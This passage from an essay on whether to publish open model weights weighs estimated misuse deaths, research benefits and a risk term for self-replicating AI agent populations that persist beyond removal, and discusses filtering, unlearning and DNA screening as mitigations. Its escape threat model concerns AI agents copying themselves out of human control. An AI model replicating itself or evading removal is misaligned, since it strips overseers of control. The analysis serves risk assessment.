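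The example counts a full year of misuse against the release, but an equally capable model might appear sooner. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggests that the gap between open and closed models, or between Chinese and American ones, has shrunk from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. At 100,000 deaths a year, a closed developer that published its best model would then cause 25,000 to 42,000 deaths from misuse, instead of 50,000 to 75,000. The gap may have shrunk less than this, because *On Kimi K3*, a post on the blog thezvi, notes that a preliminary score puts the model exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

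A shorter lead doesn't shrink every term equally, so it can change the total's sign as well as its size. Suppose the original values describe a release that would have no equal for a year, but the real lead is four months. Research, pace and misuse all fall to a third of their values, and the break-even *a* falls from 0.033 to 0.011 points. The danger from agents would fall by less if a population that became established in those four months survived after the next model came out.

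A model with *a* at 0.02 points over a full year is comfortably below the break-even value. If the shorter lead removes a third of that danger, *a* is still 0.013 points, and the release now causes more deaths than it prevents. Here, having competitors close behind reduces the benefit more than the harm, although it is usually an argument that a release does little harm. A discovery that comes four months early is soon worth little, while a population of agents that nobody can remove remains.

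### Choices that don't depend on the sign

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can reduce the harm without settling whether the release is good overall. Greenblatt thinks that filtering dangerous virology out of the training data, or making the model unlearn it, might cut the risk of bioterrorism by a half to two-thirds, even though a determined attacker could train the model on the material again. By his figures, that would save 50,000 to 67,000 lives a year. He also wants companies that publish such models to campaign for better screening of DNA orders, which he thinks could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

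Publishing a smaller model is less obviously safe. If it provided 80% of the research benefit and added nothing to misuse or the pace of development, it would save about 1.9 million lives with *a* in the low case, slightly more than the large model. But the self-replication tests suggest that *a* may be higher for small models, which fit on more machines. A developer choosing between the two should test whether the smaller one can copy itself, even if its scores on general benchmarks are unremarkable.
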